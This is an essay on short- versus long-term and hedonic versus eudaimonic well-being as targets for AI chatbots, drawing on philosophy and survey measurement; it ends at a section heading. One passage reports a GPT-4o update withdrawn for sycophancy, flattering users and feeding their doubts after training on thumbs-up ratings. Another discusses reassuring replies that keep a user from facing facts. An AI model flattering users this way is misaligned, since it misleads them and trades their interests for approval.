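# Short-term and long-term well-being as a target for AI systems

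## Pleasure, flourishing and the time over which they are counted

Well-being is how good a person's life is for that person. Researchers disagree about what it consists in, but most work in psychology is organised around two answers. The hedonic conception is that people are well when they feel good, while the eudaimonic conception is that they are well when they live and function well. Researchers can study either kind over a few minutes or over decades. These choices matter for conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT because people now consult them about their relationships and hard decisions. A company that wants such a system to benefit its users has to measure that benefit somehow, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that any well-being metric rests on assumptions about what well-being is.

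Suppose that a woman's partner has gone quiet. Every evening she asks a chatbot whether he still loves her, and reads that people often withdraw under strain and that silence seldom means love has gone. She feels better and sleeps, but after three months of calmer nights she has not yet asked him. Whether the replies did her good depends partly on what "good" means and partly on facts that nobody in the conversation has. He may have been exhausted from work, in which case the reassurance spared them both a pointless quarrel. Or the relationship may have effectively ended in the first week, in which case the replies kept her from facing that for about three months.

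### Two conceptions

The hedonic conception equates well-being with pleasure and the absence of pain or distress. Ryan and Deci (2001), in *On Happiness and Human Potentials*, trace it to the Greek philosopher Aristippus, who thought happiness was the total of a person's pleasant moments. These include pleasures of the mind, such as good company or reaching a goal. Most psychologists in this tradition measure subjective well-being, which combines pleasant mood, little unpleasant mood and satisfaction with life. Others concentrate on suffering. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* gives the example of the U-index, which measures the share of their time people spend in an unpleasant state. By that standard, the chatbot helped the woman every evening it calmed her, and a critic would have to point to distress its replies caused at some other time.

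The eudaimonic conception equates well-being with living well, which consists of meaning, growth, competence, autonomy and good relationships. It goes back to Aristotle, and well-being of this kind is called flourishing when it lasts over a life or a long part of one. In Ryan and Deci's version, self-determination theory, people need autonomy, competence and relatedness (close ties to others) to thrive. Eudaimonic theorists maintain that some things people want and enjoy are bad for them. Ryan, Huta and Deci (2008), in *Living well*, add that the hedonic approach focuses on an outcome, happiness or pleasure, while the eudaimonic approach focuses more on the process of living. For the woman with the silent partner, that process means finding out how things stand, talking to him and making up her own mind. On the eudaimonic view, a calm evening that helps her avoid all this is worth little,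 however pleasant.

The division between hedonic and eudaimonic well-being comes from Greek philosophy but is recent in psychology. Ryff (2024), whose own model of psychological well-being is eudaimonic, recalls that earlier research on happiness and life satisfaction was little concerned with philosophy, and that Ryan and Deci divided the field into these two traditions only at the turn of the century. Hedonic researchers still object that eudaimonic criteria let experts decide what is good for other people, and eudaimonic researchers reply that feeling satisfied is an unreliable sign of a healthy life.

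### Two distinctions that are easy to merge

Writers on AI often contrast short-term pleasure with long-term flourishing. This contrast combines two separate choices, whether to count feeling or functioning, and the horizon, or length of time, over which to count it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make both choices in *Position*, a paper that calls for language models optimised for well-being. They define well-being as the extent to which an interaction supports "longer-horizon functioning and life outcomes", as opposed to improving momentary feeling. Either feeling or functioning can be counted over a short or a long horizon, which gives four combinations.

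| | Over an evening | Over years |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonic: feeling good | Pleasure now. She reads that the silence is probably tiredness, and her worry lifts before bed. | Pleasure summed over a life. The chatbot suggests a talk with her partner that spoils this week and spares her years of anxious nights. |
| Eudaimonic: living well | A felt sense of meaning now. With the chatbot's help she writes down what the relationship has meant to her, and the hour feels important. | Flourishing over years. She practises raising hard subjects with the chatbot and becomes better at it, with this partner or a later one. |

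Researchers have studied immediate pleasure most directly because they can measure it without waiting. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) had participants hold three five-minute conversations with a chatbot on emotional topics and rate their momentary happiness, while a comparison group wrote journal entries on the same topics. The chatbot conversations improved people's ratings. This is a real benefit, but it leaves open how such conversations affect later pleasure, or flourishing now or later.

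A strict hedonist can object to nightly reassurance from an AI system without appealing to meaning or growth. If each reply gives the user one calm evening but causes two anxious ones later, it reduces their total pleasure. Because the conflict is between pleasure now and more pleasure overall, a company could resolve it by counting pleasure over a longer period, without changing its conception of well-being.

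The two conceptions of well-being can also give different results at the same moment. Ryan and Deci cite research by Nix and colleagues, who found that people who succeeded at an activity were happy afterwards whether they felt pressured to do it or felt they were acting freely. Only those who felt they were acting freely also had vitality, a sense of energy and aliveness that is closer to eudaimonic well-being.

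A felt sense of meaning is the cell that readers most easily overlook, and it exists largely because psychologists changed how they use the term eudaimonia. Aristotle meant it as an objective standard for a life. Heintzelman (2018) explains in *Eudaimonia in the Contemporary Science of Subjective Well-Being* that psychologists now treat it as a subjective state that a person can report on a questionnaire. A person can therefore report a strong sense of meaning while her life falls short of Aristotle's standard. Suppose the chatbot's replies present the woman's waiting as devotion. She may then find her evenings full of meaning and score well on a questionnaire about it, even though her relationship has not changed. A developer who replaced a pleasure rating with a meaning rating taken at the same moment would have changed the conception of well-being but kept the short horizon.

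### How far "short-term equals hedonic" holds

It is roughly right to equate pleasure with short-term well-being and flourishing with long-term well-being, because relief usually comes at once, while competence and trust take repetition. In the most direct test, *Pursuing Pleasure or Virtue* (Huta and Ryan, 2009), undergraduates were asked to add at least one activity a day for ten days. The researchers randomly assigned 59 students to hedonic activities and 54 to eudaimonic ones, and let them choose the activities themselves. The hedonic group mostly slept more, socialised, listened to music or watched television. The eudaimonic group helped people, studied extra hard, finished assignments early or forgave someone. The students filled in questionnaires before the ten days, just after them and three months later. These measured seven outcomes: positive mood, negative mood, freedom from worry,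 meaning, vitality, life satisfaction and "elevating experience" (awe and inspiration).

Just after the ten days, the hedonic group had improved on five of the seven outcomes and the eudaimonic group on two. At three months, the hedonic group had improved on three and the eudaimonic group on five.

This is moderate evidence. Only 38 of the 59 students in one group and 33 of the 54 in the other completed the last questionnaire, although those who dropped out had looked no different at the start. The trial had no third group that carried on as usual, so some of the changes may reflect the time of year. When the groups were compared directly, one clearly did better than the other only on positive mood and freedom from worry just after the ten days. The three-month pattern is based on changes within each group.

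Several details also count against equating pleasure with the short term and flourishing with the long term. The eudaimonic group's gain in meaning came immediately and was no longer detectable at three months, when the hedonic group still felt less negative, more carefree and more vital than before. Positive mood, the most hedonic outcome measured, rose late in the eudaimonic group. Huta and Ryan suggest that eudaimonic activity may bring pleasure when it finally produces results, or may slowly build skills that lift a person's usual mood.

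Surveys of AI's effects also show that short-term effects can be eudaimonic and long-term effects hedonic. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the near-term value of AI systems with their long-term risks. The near-term benefits it lists include greater confidence in one's own abilities and a stronger sense of autonomy, which are eudaimonic goods, while the long-term risks it discusses include loneliness and distress at separation from an AI companion, which are hedonic harms.

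Pain can mislead in the same way. To show that present pain can serve long-term well-being, Anderson and colleagues give the examples of a woman in labour, who may be in great pain and extremely happy, and an athlete whose body hurts during a personal record. But in both cases part of the reward arrives with the pain, as joy or pride. The case of the woman with the silent partner is harder, because an honest conversation with him may bring her nothing good for weeks. A painful reply also doesn't always lead to a later benefit. A chatbot that bluntly told her to leave could hurt her tonight and also be wrong.

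### What a company trains on, and what it can see

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first adjust its internal numbers, often many billions of them, until it predicts passages from a huge body of writing well. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, but it is not yet good at conversation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's next steps. OpenAI first trains the base model on examples of ideal replies written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies to a prompt, the company scores them with a set of reward signals, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

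Preference training is the part of this process in which the scores come from what people prefer. Usually, raters compare candidate replies and mark the better one, and developers often fit a second model to those choices so that it can score far more replies than people could read. Preference is one signal among several, and OpenAI also lists correctness, safety and agreement with its written rules. For a question about a bug in a program, a rater's preference is a decent guide because the rater can check whether the code runs. A rater comparing two replies to the woman's question can tell which is kinder and clearer, but cannot know which would leave her better off by spring.

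Once a system is in use, the company gets more signals at almost no cost. The most direct is the session rating, a user's judgement of a reply or conversation, given during or just after it, such as a click on a thumbs-up button. OpenAI also tests candidate models on a small share of users and looks at their ratings, their choices between two replies and their patterns of use. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 at about 29,000 messages a second, from more than 700 million weekly users. Companies can also easily count return visits. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company pays attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, because a return shows that they found the product useful.

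On every one of these signals the woman's three months look excellent. She clicks thumbs-up, writes a good many messages and returns every day.

The company rarely learns how a person fares days, weeks or months after a conversation. Anderson and colleagues write that platforms seldom observe whether a conversation changed what the user did or helped with the problem that brought them there. Someone has to ask the user later, and the answers arrive late and in small numbers, which makes them hard to use for training. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* adds that time on a site is simple to record, but the effect of one app on a person's well-being is hard to isolate because so much else in their life affects it. Well-being measures therefore cost more, developers use them less, and they have less influence on design. Companies instead use proxies, which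 are measurable stand-ins for the thing they care about.

Proxies can fail quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The update's training had included thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal. The small group of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. Within days of the release, OpenAI began to withdraw it because it was sycophantic. It agreed with and flattered users without a factual basis, and in some cases fed their anger or doubts.

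The companies already state aims that extend beyond a single session. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, says Claude should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without paternalism (steering people against their wishes for their own good). It accepts reliance on Claude that the person would endorse on reflection. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that ChatGPT should help a user think through the question "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" rather than answer it. Both aims fit the woman's case well, but neither company could tell from a thumbs-up whether it had met its aim, because only she can say whether she would endorse her nightly habit on reflection or be dismayed by it.

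Finally, suppose she stops using the chatbot. She may have talked to her partner and no longer need to ask, or she may have given up on both him and the chatbot. OpenAI says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. In both cases, though, the company's records show a daily user who did not return.

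## What the main theories of well-being would have a system promote

Whether three months of calmer evenings did the woman any good depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) divides theories of well-being into three families, following the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 classification. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain affect well-being. Desire theorists hold that people are well off when they get what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people apart from any pleasure they give or desires they satisfy.

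Psychologists took the eudaimonic conception from Aristotle, whose view fits Parfit's scheme awkwardly. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against the scheme and proposes a more expansive one. Parfit's scheme is still the usual starting point, and each of its families of theories implies that a chatbot should do something different.

### Hedonism and the sum of moments

The case for hedonism starts from the thought that it would be odd if something benefited a person who never got any enjoyment from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* adds that what is good for a person should be linked in some way to what seems good to that person, and that pleasure seems good to nearly everyone.

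Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, turned this into a procedure in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He held that a pleasure is worth more if it is more intense, lasts longer, is more certain or is nearer in time. To judge an act, one adds up the pleasures and pains it first produces and those that follow from them, then subtracts the pains from the pleasures. Bentham called a pleasure "pure" if it was unlikely to be followed by pain. The chatbot's reassurance is pleasant and reliable, but it is not very pure if the woman's worry returns by breakfast.

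The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave the sum a modern form in *Objective happiness* (1999), which proposed scoring each moment by how good or bad it is for the person, with a natural zero at "neither pleasant nor unpleasant". If u(t) is the score at time t, the value of an episode is the integral ∫u(t)dt, and objective happiness over a period is the average score. Kahneman meant the score to reflect the brain's running evaluation of its current state, which shows in the body and in behaviour as well as in feeling, so he didn't think it could be purely hedonic.

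Some invented figures show how the sum works. Suppose that, on a scale from −5 to +5, the reassuring reply gives the woman three hours at +2 each evening (+6), and doubt returns the next day for five hours at −2 (−10). The net loss is 4 a day. If she instead asks her partner how things stand, the talk gives her three hours at −4 (−12), followed by five hours at −3 on each of the next ten days (−15 a day). After that the matter stops troubling her.

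| Running total after | Nightly reassurance | One honest talk |
|---|---|---|
| The first evening | +6 | −12 |
| 11 days | −44 | −162 |
| 41 days | −164 | −162 |
| 90 days | −360 | −162 |

A company that asked users how they felt after two weeks would still prefer the reassurance. A hedonist who counted all ninety days would reject it, and a consistent hedonist counts the whole life, because an hour of misery in March matters as much as one tonight. Bentham listed nearness among the things that add to a pleasure's value, but later hedonists such as Henry Sidgwick denied that the date of a feeling matters in itself. If the woman's doubt stays away the next morning, however, reassurance gains 6 a day and a hedonist would not object to it.

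A hedonist would have a conversational system choose whatever reply leads to the best balance of pleasure over pain across the user's remaining life. Such a system might be less indulgent than expected and hardly ever mention pleasure, because people who consciously try to maximise their own pleasure cannot lose themselves in reading or games, and so enjoy them less. Hedonists have long recognised this problem, known as the "paradox of hedonism".

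The sum also assumes that an hour at +4 is worth exactly two hours at +2, and that enough small pleasures can outweigh anything. Critics test this with a thought experiment in which a soul chooses between eighty years of a rich human life and the life of an oyster that feels only the faintest pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes. On Bentham's arithmetic, the oyster's life is better if it is long enough. Some people accept this, but many say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived.

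John Stuart Mill grew up on Bentham's ideas and wanted to defend hedonism against the charge that it was a philosophy for pigs. In *Utilitarianism*, he argued that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount. His test for quality was the preference of people who know both pleasures. If nearly all of them would choose one even though it comes with more discontent, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other, it is the higher pleasure. Mill thought such judges favour a life that uses their higher faculties.

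The usual objection is that if something other than pleasantness makes higher pleasures better, Mill is no longer a hedonist. Hauskeller finds the first part of Mill's reply consistent, since humans may need specifically human pleasures to stay satisfied. Mill's refusal to trade a higher pleasure for any amount of a lower one is harder to reconcile with hedonism, because intensity and duration then no longer determine which pleasure is better.

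By Mill's test, a user who has only ever had soothing replies is not a competent judge of whether they are better than difficult ones, so a company has reason to doubt that user's approval. Mill also thought that people easily lose the capacity for nobler feelings if they don't use it. If he was right, some users could come to sincerely prefer reassurance because they had lost the taste for anything harder, and a company could not tell this from their ratings.

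### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the best-known argument against hedonism in 1974. He asks the reader to imagine an offer to plug into a machine for life. The machine can give a person any experience, such as writing a great novel or bringing about world peace. It never breaks down, and the person inside doesn't know they are in it.

1. If only experience matters to well-being, then a life in the machine with better experiences than ordinary life is a better life for the person who lives it.
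2. The machine can supply better experiences than almost anyone will otherwise have.
3. So, if only experience matters, almost everyone would be better off plugged in.
4. But plugging in would be a mistake, even from the point of view of one's own well-being.
5. So something besides experience matters.

Nozick supported the fourth step by arguing that people want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, and that someone in the machine only seems to do those things. The argument counts against every theory on which well-being consists entirely of conscious states, whether or not those states are pleasures.

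The woman's case can come close to this. Suppose that her partner no longer loves her but stays out of habit, that the chatbot keeps her believing he loves her, and that she dies at ninety without finding out. A critic of reassurance can no longer point to later pain, because there isn't any. A hedonist must say that the replies did her no harm. Anyone who agrees with Nozick will object that she wanted to be loved and wasn't.

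One reply to Nozick is that people refuse the machine out of status quo bias, a preference for how things already are. Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by asking students whether they would leave if they learned that they had been in such a machine all along. Most chose to stay when their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and about half chose to stay when it was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. If people cared greatly about contact with reality, one would expect nearly everyone to leave for Monaco.

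This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. Half the students gave up a familiar life for a real one, and those who stayed may have been attached to the people and projects they knew rather than to pleasure. In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, Dan Weijers (2014) tried to write a version of the thought experiment free of such biases, and concluded that people's answers to it give no strong evidence either way.

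Hedonists can also accept that the machine repels people and explain why. People who believe that novels and friendships matter apart from the pleasure they bring will engage with them more fully and enjoy them more, so the belief could be useful even if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the hedonist's best reply and warns against dismissing hedonism on a quick reading of the thought experiment. The intuition against the machine is some evidence against hedonism, but a developer who used it alone to justify a system that tells users unwelcome truths would be relying on a contested judgement.

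### Getting what one wants

Desire theorists can easily explain what goes wrong in the machine. A person who wants to write a great novel does not get what she wants by hallucinating that she has written one. But their view spread because economists found pleasure hard to measure and compare between people, whereas they could see what people chose, so they came to treat well-being as the satisfaction of preferences. Companies that train chatbots on users' choices between two replies also rely on choices being easy to observe.

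On the simplest version, someone is better off to the extent that she gets what she wants now, so the system should give the woman the reassurance she asked for. But present desires can be terrible guides to well-being. Philosophers use the case of a boy who is so angry with his mother for keeping him from a nightclub that he wants to shoot himself to punish her. He would plainly be better off putting the gun down.

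A natural fix is to count desires over a whole life, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem with simply adding up the satisfied ones. Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for itself every morning, and suffering if the person goes without. Someone who became addicted would satisfy thousands of desires she would not otherwise have had, so if the total is what counts, she has good reason to start taking the drug. Nightly reassurance from an AI system could work the same way. If each answer makes a user want another the next evening, a system that counted satisfied requests would count this effect as a benefit to her.

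Desire theorists can answer Parfit by giving priority to what a person wants for her life as a whole. Most people don't want to be addicts, and the woman may not want to be someone who needs a chatbot's permission to sleep. Psychologists usually class life satisfaction as hedonic, but it arguably belongs with desire theories, because someone who says she is satisfied with her life is comparing it with what she wants from it.

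People can also want the wrong life out of ignorance. In another standard case, an orphan raised in a monastery stays there instead of leaving to work as a cook or gardener because he cannot picture the alternatives, though he might be happier outside. Informed-desire theorists therefore ask what a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts. Anthropic comes close to this view when it accepts reliance on Claude that the user would endorse on reflection. For the woman, the most important fact is whether her partner still loves her. The chatbot cannot tell her that, so the best it can do for her informed desires is to help her find out.

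Suppose the woman wants to stay with her partner but would want to leave if she knew everything. A system that steered her towards leaving would not satisfy any desire she has. An informed-desire theorist who thinks this benefits her has in effect adopted an objective-list theory, and is using her hypothetical wishes as evidence of what belongs on the list. The difference matters because "what you would want if you knew better" sounds more respectful of the user than "what is good for you", though both can justify the same reply.

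Requiring desires to be informed also leaves an old puzzle unsolved. The American philosopher John Rawls described a gifted mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on the lawns of Harvard. An informed-desire theorist must say that counting grass is the best life for her. Some people accept that. Others object, following Aristotle, that people want things because they think them good, so wanting cannot be what makes them good. A chatbot working from informed desires would ask her a few questions to check that she understood her options, then help her plan the counting.

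### Why flourishing cannot be handed over

Aristotle begins the *Nicomachean Ethics* by observing that people do things for the sake of other things. They make bridles in order to ride, and they ride for some further purpose. He argues that if all this has a point, there must be something people want only for itself. People agree to call it eudaimonia, or living well, but disagree about what it is.

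Aristotle identifies the human good by looking for the human function, the activity characteristic of human beings. A flute-player's good lies in playing the flute well, so if human beings have a function, their good lies in performing it well. He concludes that this function is the use of reason, since we share growth with plants and perception with horses. Performing any activity well means performing it with the excellence, or virtue, proper to it. The human good is therefore activity of the soul in accordance with virtue. Aristotle adds that it takes a complete life, because one good day does not make a person happy.

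The argument's weakest premise is that humans have a function. In a numbered reconstruction from Boise State University (2021), the support for this premise is that carpenters, eyes and hands all have functions, so it would be absurd if the human being who is the carpenter, and who has the eyes and hands, had none. But a whole need not have a function just because its parts do. And even if virtue makes someone a good example of a human being, it does not follow that being a good example is good for her.

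The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* describes a related objection, that the function argument is too general to show that courage or justice belongs to a good life. One reply is that Aristotle first offers only an outline and fills it in later by describing the virtues. Another is that he was writing for people who already enjoyed acting well and wanted to understand why it was worthwhile. Neither reply would do much to persuade a sceptic. However, the part of Aristotle's view that matters most for AI does not depend on the function argument.

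Aristotle claims that living well is something a person does. He observes that someone could have every virtue and sleep through life, and that the Olympic Games crown the people who compete, not the strongest people present. He also holds that people acquire virtue of character only through practice, becoming brave by doing brave things just as they become builders by building. If a chatbot writes the woman a perfect message to her partner and she sends it unread, the silence may end and she may be glad, but she still has not worked out what she thinks or found the nerve to say it.

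An Aristotelian would therefore have the system help the woman with her own thinking and leave the decision and the conversation to her. It could ask what she has noticed, or let her rehearse. How much more it could give depends on what Aristotle means when he says that happiness needs external goods such as friends and money. *Wishing for Fortune, Choosing Activity* describes a dispute among scholars over whether these goods are parts of happiness or only conditions for it. A system that helped someone find a friend would directly give her part of a good life on the first reading, but only the chance to live one on the second.

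Critics call this ideal elitist and detached from what the person cares about. Aristotle partly answered both charges. He thought anyone not incapable of virtue could become happy through study and care, and *Aristotle's Virtue Ethics* notes that he insisted the highest good be within an average person's reach. He was thinking of free men, though, so his own version would have excluded the woman. On the second charge, he thought good people enjoy acting well, so their lives need no pleasure added from outside. But that holds only for people who have already acquired the virtues, so it doesn't comfort the woman the night before a conversation she dreads.

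Few designers have tried to build technology that helps people develop virtue in Aristotle's sense. In *Fostering Eudaimonia*, Dhiman, O’Donnell and colleagues (2025) draw on an earlier review of 21 frameworks and rules of thumb for designing technology that supports eudaimonic well-being. They report that this work leaves the development of virtues largely unexplored. They propose a workshop on how design might help people practise practical wisdom, the ability to judge what is worth doing in a particular situation. They have no results yet from a working system.

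### Objective lists, and what psychologists borrowed

Most psychologists who call their work eudaimonic use something closer to an objective list. Martin Seligman, a founder of positive psychology, names positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Self-determination theory names three needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers should aim at human flourishing as well as at preventing harm. It describes flourishing in current research as spanning health, life satisfaction, purpose, character and close relationships. Researchers can ask about each of these goods in a questionnaire.

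The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Aristotle assumed anyone could list good things and wanted to know which of them the others are for. His answer was a single activity, exercising reason well over a lifetime, with pleasure, honour and friendship organized around it. Even if a person scored highly this month on every item in a psychologist's list, Aristotle would still want to know how she came to have those goods and what she did with them.

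Objective list theories have the advantage of matching what people say when they think about particular lives. Knowledge and friendship seem to make a life better even where they add no pleasure, and the experience machine objection to hedonism is persuasive largely because life in the machine lacks such things. List theorists disagree about why the items belong on the list. Perfectionists say that the items develop human nature, others say that they meet basic needs, and some say that each is good in its own way and nothing more unites them. They all rely on considered judgement to decide what to include, as hedonists and desire theorists do when they decide that only pleasure or satisfied desire counts.

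Objective list theories are more open to the charge of elitism than Aristotle's theory, because a list can include things that a person neither wants nor enjoys. One response is to say that knowledge or friendship benefits someone only if she also wants or enjoys it. Another is to put autonomy on the list, so that running a person's life for her takes away one of the goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that a theory of well-being does not by itself permit anyone to interfere. A developer could think that a user would be better off reading Shakespeare and still build a system that helps him with his crossword.

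A list theorist would have the system promote several goods. For the woman, these might include her peace of mind, her relationship, her understanding of it and her independence. A reply that calmed her but kept her ignorant would be good for her peace of mind and bad for her understanding of the relationship. Most lists don't include weights for comparing such goods, so a company that turned a list into a single training score would have to make them up.

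### Whether a life is the sum of its moments

The theories also leave open how to combine well-being at different times. Kahneman's average ignores the order of moments. He defended this with the example of a music lover who listens with delight to a long recording of a symphony until a scratch near the end makes a horrible noise, and who then says the noise ruined the whole experience. In Kahneman's view, it ruined only the memory, since the half hour of pleasure had already happened.

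The American philosopher David Velleman argued in *Well-Being and Time* (1991) that the value of a life can't be found by any method of adding up momentary well-being. Most people think a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that starts well and declines, even if both contain the same total well-being. Velleman explained this by arguing that later events change the meaning of earlier ones. He compared two people who each have ten years of unhappy marriage followed by years of contentment. One divorces, is happy with somebody new, and comes to see the first ten years as wasted. The other works through the trouble with the same partner and comes to see those years as the foundation of what followed. The moments could be equally good in both lives, but the bad years were wasted only in the first.

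Defenders of the sum reply that the totals in the example are not really equal, because the couple who saved their marriage can enjoy looking back and the divorced person has regrets. If the totals are equal even after counting every regret and fond memory, it is less obvious that one life went better than the other. People may also prefer the rising life because it makes a better story, just as they overrate the scratch on the record.

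This reply keeps hedonism tenable, but it doesn't settle the case of the marriages. Many people care whether their hard years led to anything, apart from how they feel about it afterwards, and a desire theorist or a list theorist can count that toward well-being. Kahneman moved some way in this direction. He told an interviewer in 2018 that people want to be satisfied with the story they tell about their lives, and that he had come to think this mattered more than how they feel from moment to moment.

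If Velleman is right, no measurement taken during the woman's three months could settle how good they were for her. They might turn out to be time she needed to gather her courage, or time she lost. Some philosophers go further and say that well-being belongs only to whole lives, which would make it meaningless to ask how well off someone was on a single evening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Ben Bramble for this view and Ben Bradley for a response to it. Most people would probably reject Bramble's view, because a toothache seems bad for the person who has it while it lasts.

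### Agreement in practice, and where it ends

These disputes matter less in ordinary cases. The Gradient reports no consensus on what well-being is but wide agreement on what makes lives go well, such as supportive relationships, engaging work, a sense of growth and good feelings. These are pleasant, people want them, and they appear on most lists of what is good for people. Nearly every theorist would also refuse to judge the woman's evenings by how she felt at bedtime. The exception is someone who counts only present desires, a view hardly anyone defends as an account of a whole life. If her partner is drifting away and she will eventually find out, a hedonist, an informed-desire theorist and an Aristotelian would all have the chatbot help her talk to him.

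The theories agree here largely because the truth is going to come out, and they disagree when it won't. Suppose a man with a few weeks to live asks a chatbot whether the memoir he has just finished is any good. It isn't, and nobody else will read it while he is alive. A hedonist would praise it. A desire theorist would ask whether he wants to feel proud or to have written something good, and in the second case praise gives him nothing he wants. An Aristotelian might offer to help him improve a chapter that could still be better. Longer follow-up studies will not settle the disagreement, since he has no later life in which one answer could prove better than the others. The system still has to reply, and the people who trained it have influenced which of these responses it will give.

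Laukkonen and colleagues would leave users and their communities much of the choice about what kind of flourishing a system should support. That is a reasonable answer to who decides, but it already gives great weight to autonomy. A strict hedonist would grant people this choice only if having it made them happier. The company also has to pick a default for users who have never thought about the matter and have set no preference. If it trains the system on users' immediate ratings of its replies, the system will probably praise users by default.

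## How each kind of well-being is measured, and how far the measures overlap

A company that did not want its system to praise every memoir by default would need another measure to train it on, or at least to judge it by. Psychologists have developed many. *Measuring well-being* (Goodman, Disabato and colleagues, 2017) cites a review of 99 questionnaires that together cover 196 aspects of well-being. Those aspects could be combined into more than two billion different five-part models.

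These questionnaires all rely on self-reports. Researchers disagree about whether the hedonic and eudaimonic ones measure the same thing. If they do, a company could use a quick mood rating, which costs much less to collect than a questionnaire about purpose and growth.

### How an answer becomes a score

To measure well-being by survey, a researcher chooses a question, the period it covers, a set of answers with a number for each, and a rule for combining the numbers. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), a guide for national statistical offices, recommends a scale from 0 to 10 for most questions. It advises using words only at the two ends, because people interpret labels such as "somewhat satisfied" differently and translators struggle with them. For moods, it recommends asking about the past 24 hours or less, because over longer periods people report what they remember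 rather than what they felt. It also advises against a single scale from very sad to very happy, since a person can feel very sad and very happy on the same day.

The World Health Organization's WHO-5 index is short enough to score by hand. It asks how much of the past two weeks a person has felt cheerful, calm, active, rested on waking and interested in daily life. Each answer scores from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time), and the researcher adds the five scores and multiplies the total by 4. In an invented example, the woman with the silent partner fills it in just before she begins asking the chatbot about him, and again a month later.

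| In the past two weeks she felt | Before | A month later |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 2 | 2 |
| Calm | 1 | 4 |
| Active | 2 | 2 |
| Rested on waking | 1 | 4 |
| Interested in daily life | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 8 | 14 |
| Score out of 100 (sum × 4) | 32 | 56 |

Doctors who screen for depression with the WHO-5 commonly look further when someone scores 50 or below, so her new score would not usually prompt a further check. Her whole 24-point gain comes from the questions about calm and sleep. If she had slept as badly as ever but become far more cheerful and interested in life, her total could have been the same.

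Some questionnaires include statements where agreement indicates lower well-being, to catch people who agree with everything. Researchers reverse the scores for these statements so that a higher number always means higher well-being. For example, if answers run from 1 to 6, they subtract the answer to a statement about lacking close friends from 7, so a 2 becomes a 5. The OECD also recommends looking for people who give the same answer to every question, which may mean that they were bored or did not understand.

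Researchers usually report how well the questions in a scale hang together as Cronbach's alpha. For k questions with equal spread, whose answers correlate with one another at r̄ on average, the formula is:

α = k·r̄ / (1 + (k − 1)·r̄)

The closer alpha is to 1, the more people's totals depend on what the questions have in common, rather than on the quirks of single questions. Five questions that correlate at .70 give an alpha of .92. Three questions that correlate at .16 give only .36, but twenty such questions would give .79. A scale can therefore have a low alpha because it is short and covers varied ground, or a high one because its questions are nearly the same.

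How and when people are asked also affects their scores. The OECD reports that people give higher scores by telephone than face to face and somewhat lower ones on the web, although the web difference is sometimes negligible. It also warns against asking about well-being straight after a question that stirs strong feelings. If a chatbot asked the woman how satisfied she was with her life just after discussing her partner, she would probably give a different answer than she would at a calmer time.

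### Scales for feeling good

Experience sampling comes closest to the moment-by-moment score that Kahneman proposed. A researcher signals people at several unpredictable moments each day and asks how they feel right then. The average of many answers estimates how pleasant their days are without relying much on memory. But the signals interrupt people, who may ignore them when they are busiest or most upset.

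The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS) lists ten pleasant and ten unpleasant mood words. People rate from 1 to 5 how far each word applies over a period the researcher chooses, and each list is totalled separately. Most of the pleasant words describe energetic states such as enthusiasm, so the scale can miss the calm that a reassuring reply produces. Mekler and Hornbæk (2016) found a related problem while studying people's good experiences with technology for *Momentary Pleasure or Lasting Meaning?*. In a trial with 60 people, pleasurable and meaningful experiences did not differ in overall positive mood but did differ on single words, so the researchers added other scales, including one for serenity.

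Life satisfaction is more of a judgement than a feeling. On the Satisfaction with Life Scale, people rate how far they agree with five statements, such as that their life is close to ideal. They usually rate each from 1 to 7, so totals range from 5 to 35. Because the statements are about life as a whole, a single conversation should hardly change the total, even if it did a lot of good or harm.

The OECD's revised guidelines for national statisticians (OECD, 2025) keep a judgement, life satisfaction, as the main question. They drop three mood questions from the core set, which asked about yesterday's happiness, worry and depression. Such questions work only with large samples, because yesterday may have been unusual for any one person. The OECD replaced them with one question about pain over the past week, as an example of a feeling and not a summary of all feelings. Its longer set of mood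 questions now includes calm, which it found easier to distinguish from life satisfaction than happiness is.

### Scales for living well

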